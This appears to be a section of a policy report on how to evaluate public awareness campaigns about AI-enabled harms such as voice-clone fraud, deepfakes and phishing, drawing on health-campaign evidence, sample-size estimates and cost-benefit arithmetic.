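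Campaigns raise awareness much more reliably than they change behaviour. *The impact of mass-media campaigns on physical activity*, which summarises 22 earlier reviews, found consistent gains in awareness and modest ones in knowledge, intentions and attitudes. An agency that only asks people whether they remember its message can therefore nearly always report success. *Evaluation of the population-level impacts of the LiveLighter® obesity prevention campaign* cites research showing that effects on behaviour decline rapidly once funding ends, so a single week of advertisements about AI would be unlikely to have a lasting effect.

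### The missing evaluation of an AI campaign

None of the public programmes in the countries covered so far has published evidence that it changed how people behave. The remaining evidence is indirect and comes from the health campaigns and phishing trials, in fields where the advice has stayed much the same for decades.

The closest online comparison is a set of tips for spotting false news that Facebook showed its users. Kamali and colleagues cite an evaluation in which the tips made Americans 26.5 percent better at telling false news from true. But the improvement did not last, and the tips did not work among people who rarely used social media, which should worry a government that wants to reach pensioners.

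*Do National Security Communication Campaigns Work?* (Helmus, Hiatt and Becerra-Ornelas, 2022) recommends rigorous evaluations of government campaigns because their effects may be hard to see. Organisers of a campaign against voice fraud could measure behaviour directly by phoning consenting people some weeks later, pretending to be their bank, and recording how many hang up and call the bank's real number. If 20 percent do so without the campaign and 25 percent with it, the organisers would need about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, and more if they assign the campaign by region rather than by person. They should also place some genuine calls to check that people have not started hanging up on legitimate callers, such as their doctor.

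### When small effects are worth having

In a country with 50 million adults, a campaign that changes the behaviour of only 3 percent of them still affects 1.5 million people. Suppose that every year criminals use cloned voices to cheat 250,000 adults out of £1,000 each. If 3 percent of the victims had learned to call back, and this always stopped the fraud, the campaign would prevent 7,500 cases and save £7.5 million a year. That would easily justify a campaign costing £1 million, but not one costing £20 million unless the habit lasted for several years. The real saving would probably be smaller, because the people who follow such advice tend to be cautious already.

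This argument works when each victim suffers separately, but it is much weaker when one person's mistake can compromise a whole organisation. If 1,000 hospital employees receive a phishing email, training might reduce the number who click from 140 to 120, but the attacker may need only one of them. Such an organisation gains more from technical protection that limits what an attacker can do with a stolen password.

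The same distinction applies to deepfakes. A warning that halves the number of people who believe a false accusation is valuable in a close election, but a falsely accused official may still lose their job if their employer believes the accusation.

### Voters, journalists and buyers

Awareness may also reduce harm without changing how most people use AI. Voters can press for safety rules, journalists can ask a company about a test result, and buyers can refuse a product. Only a few people have to act for many to benefit. If a hospital manager reads about a weakness in an AI system and makes the supplier fix it, every patient is safer, even those who never heard about the weakness.

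There is little evidence that media work is effective even in public health, where campaigners have long used it to try to influence policy. *Using media to impact health policy-making*, a systematic review, found two before-and-after studies of whether media work made people comply better with laws. Both reported improvements, but media work was only one part of each programme.

A Swedish campaign tried to stop shops from selling beer to minors. The success rate of test purchases fell from 66 percent before the campaign to 44 percent two years later, but it also fell from 60 to 44 percent in a comparison area. Most of the improvement might therefore have happened anyway, and meetings with parents and shopkeepers may explain the rest.

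Two AI cases are suggestive, but neither shows that informing the public works. Australia announced a safety regulator after an incident, the Medicare breach, drew attention, and Britain's prime minister acted after experts at his institute wrote to him directly. Public concern may have made both decisions easier, but nobody has measured how much.

Tracing who uses its test results would cost a safety institute less than surveying the whole population. The institute could record which contracts, parliamentary questions and news reports use the results, then ask the people responsible what they would have done without those results. Their answers would not be proof, since people are poor judges of what influenced them.
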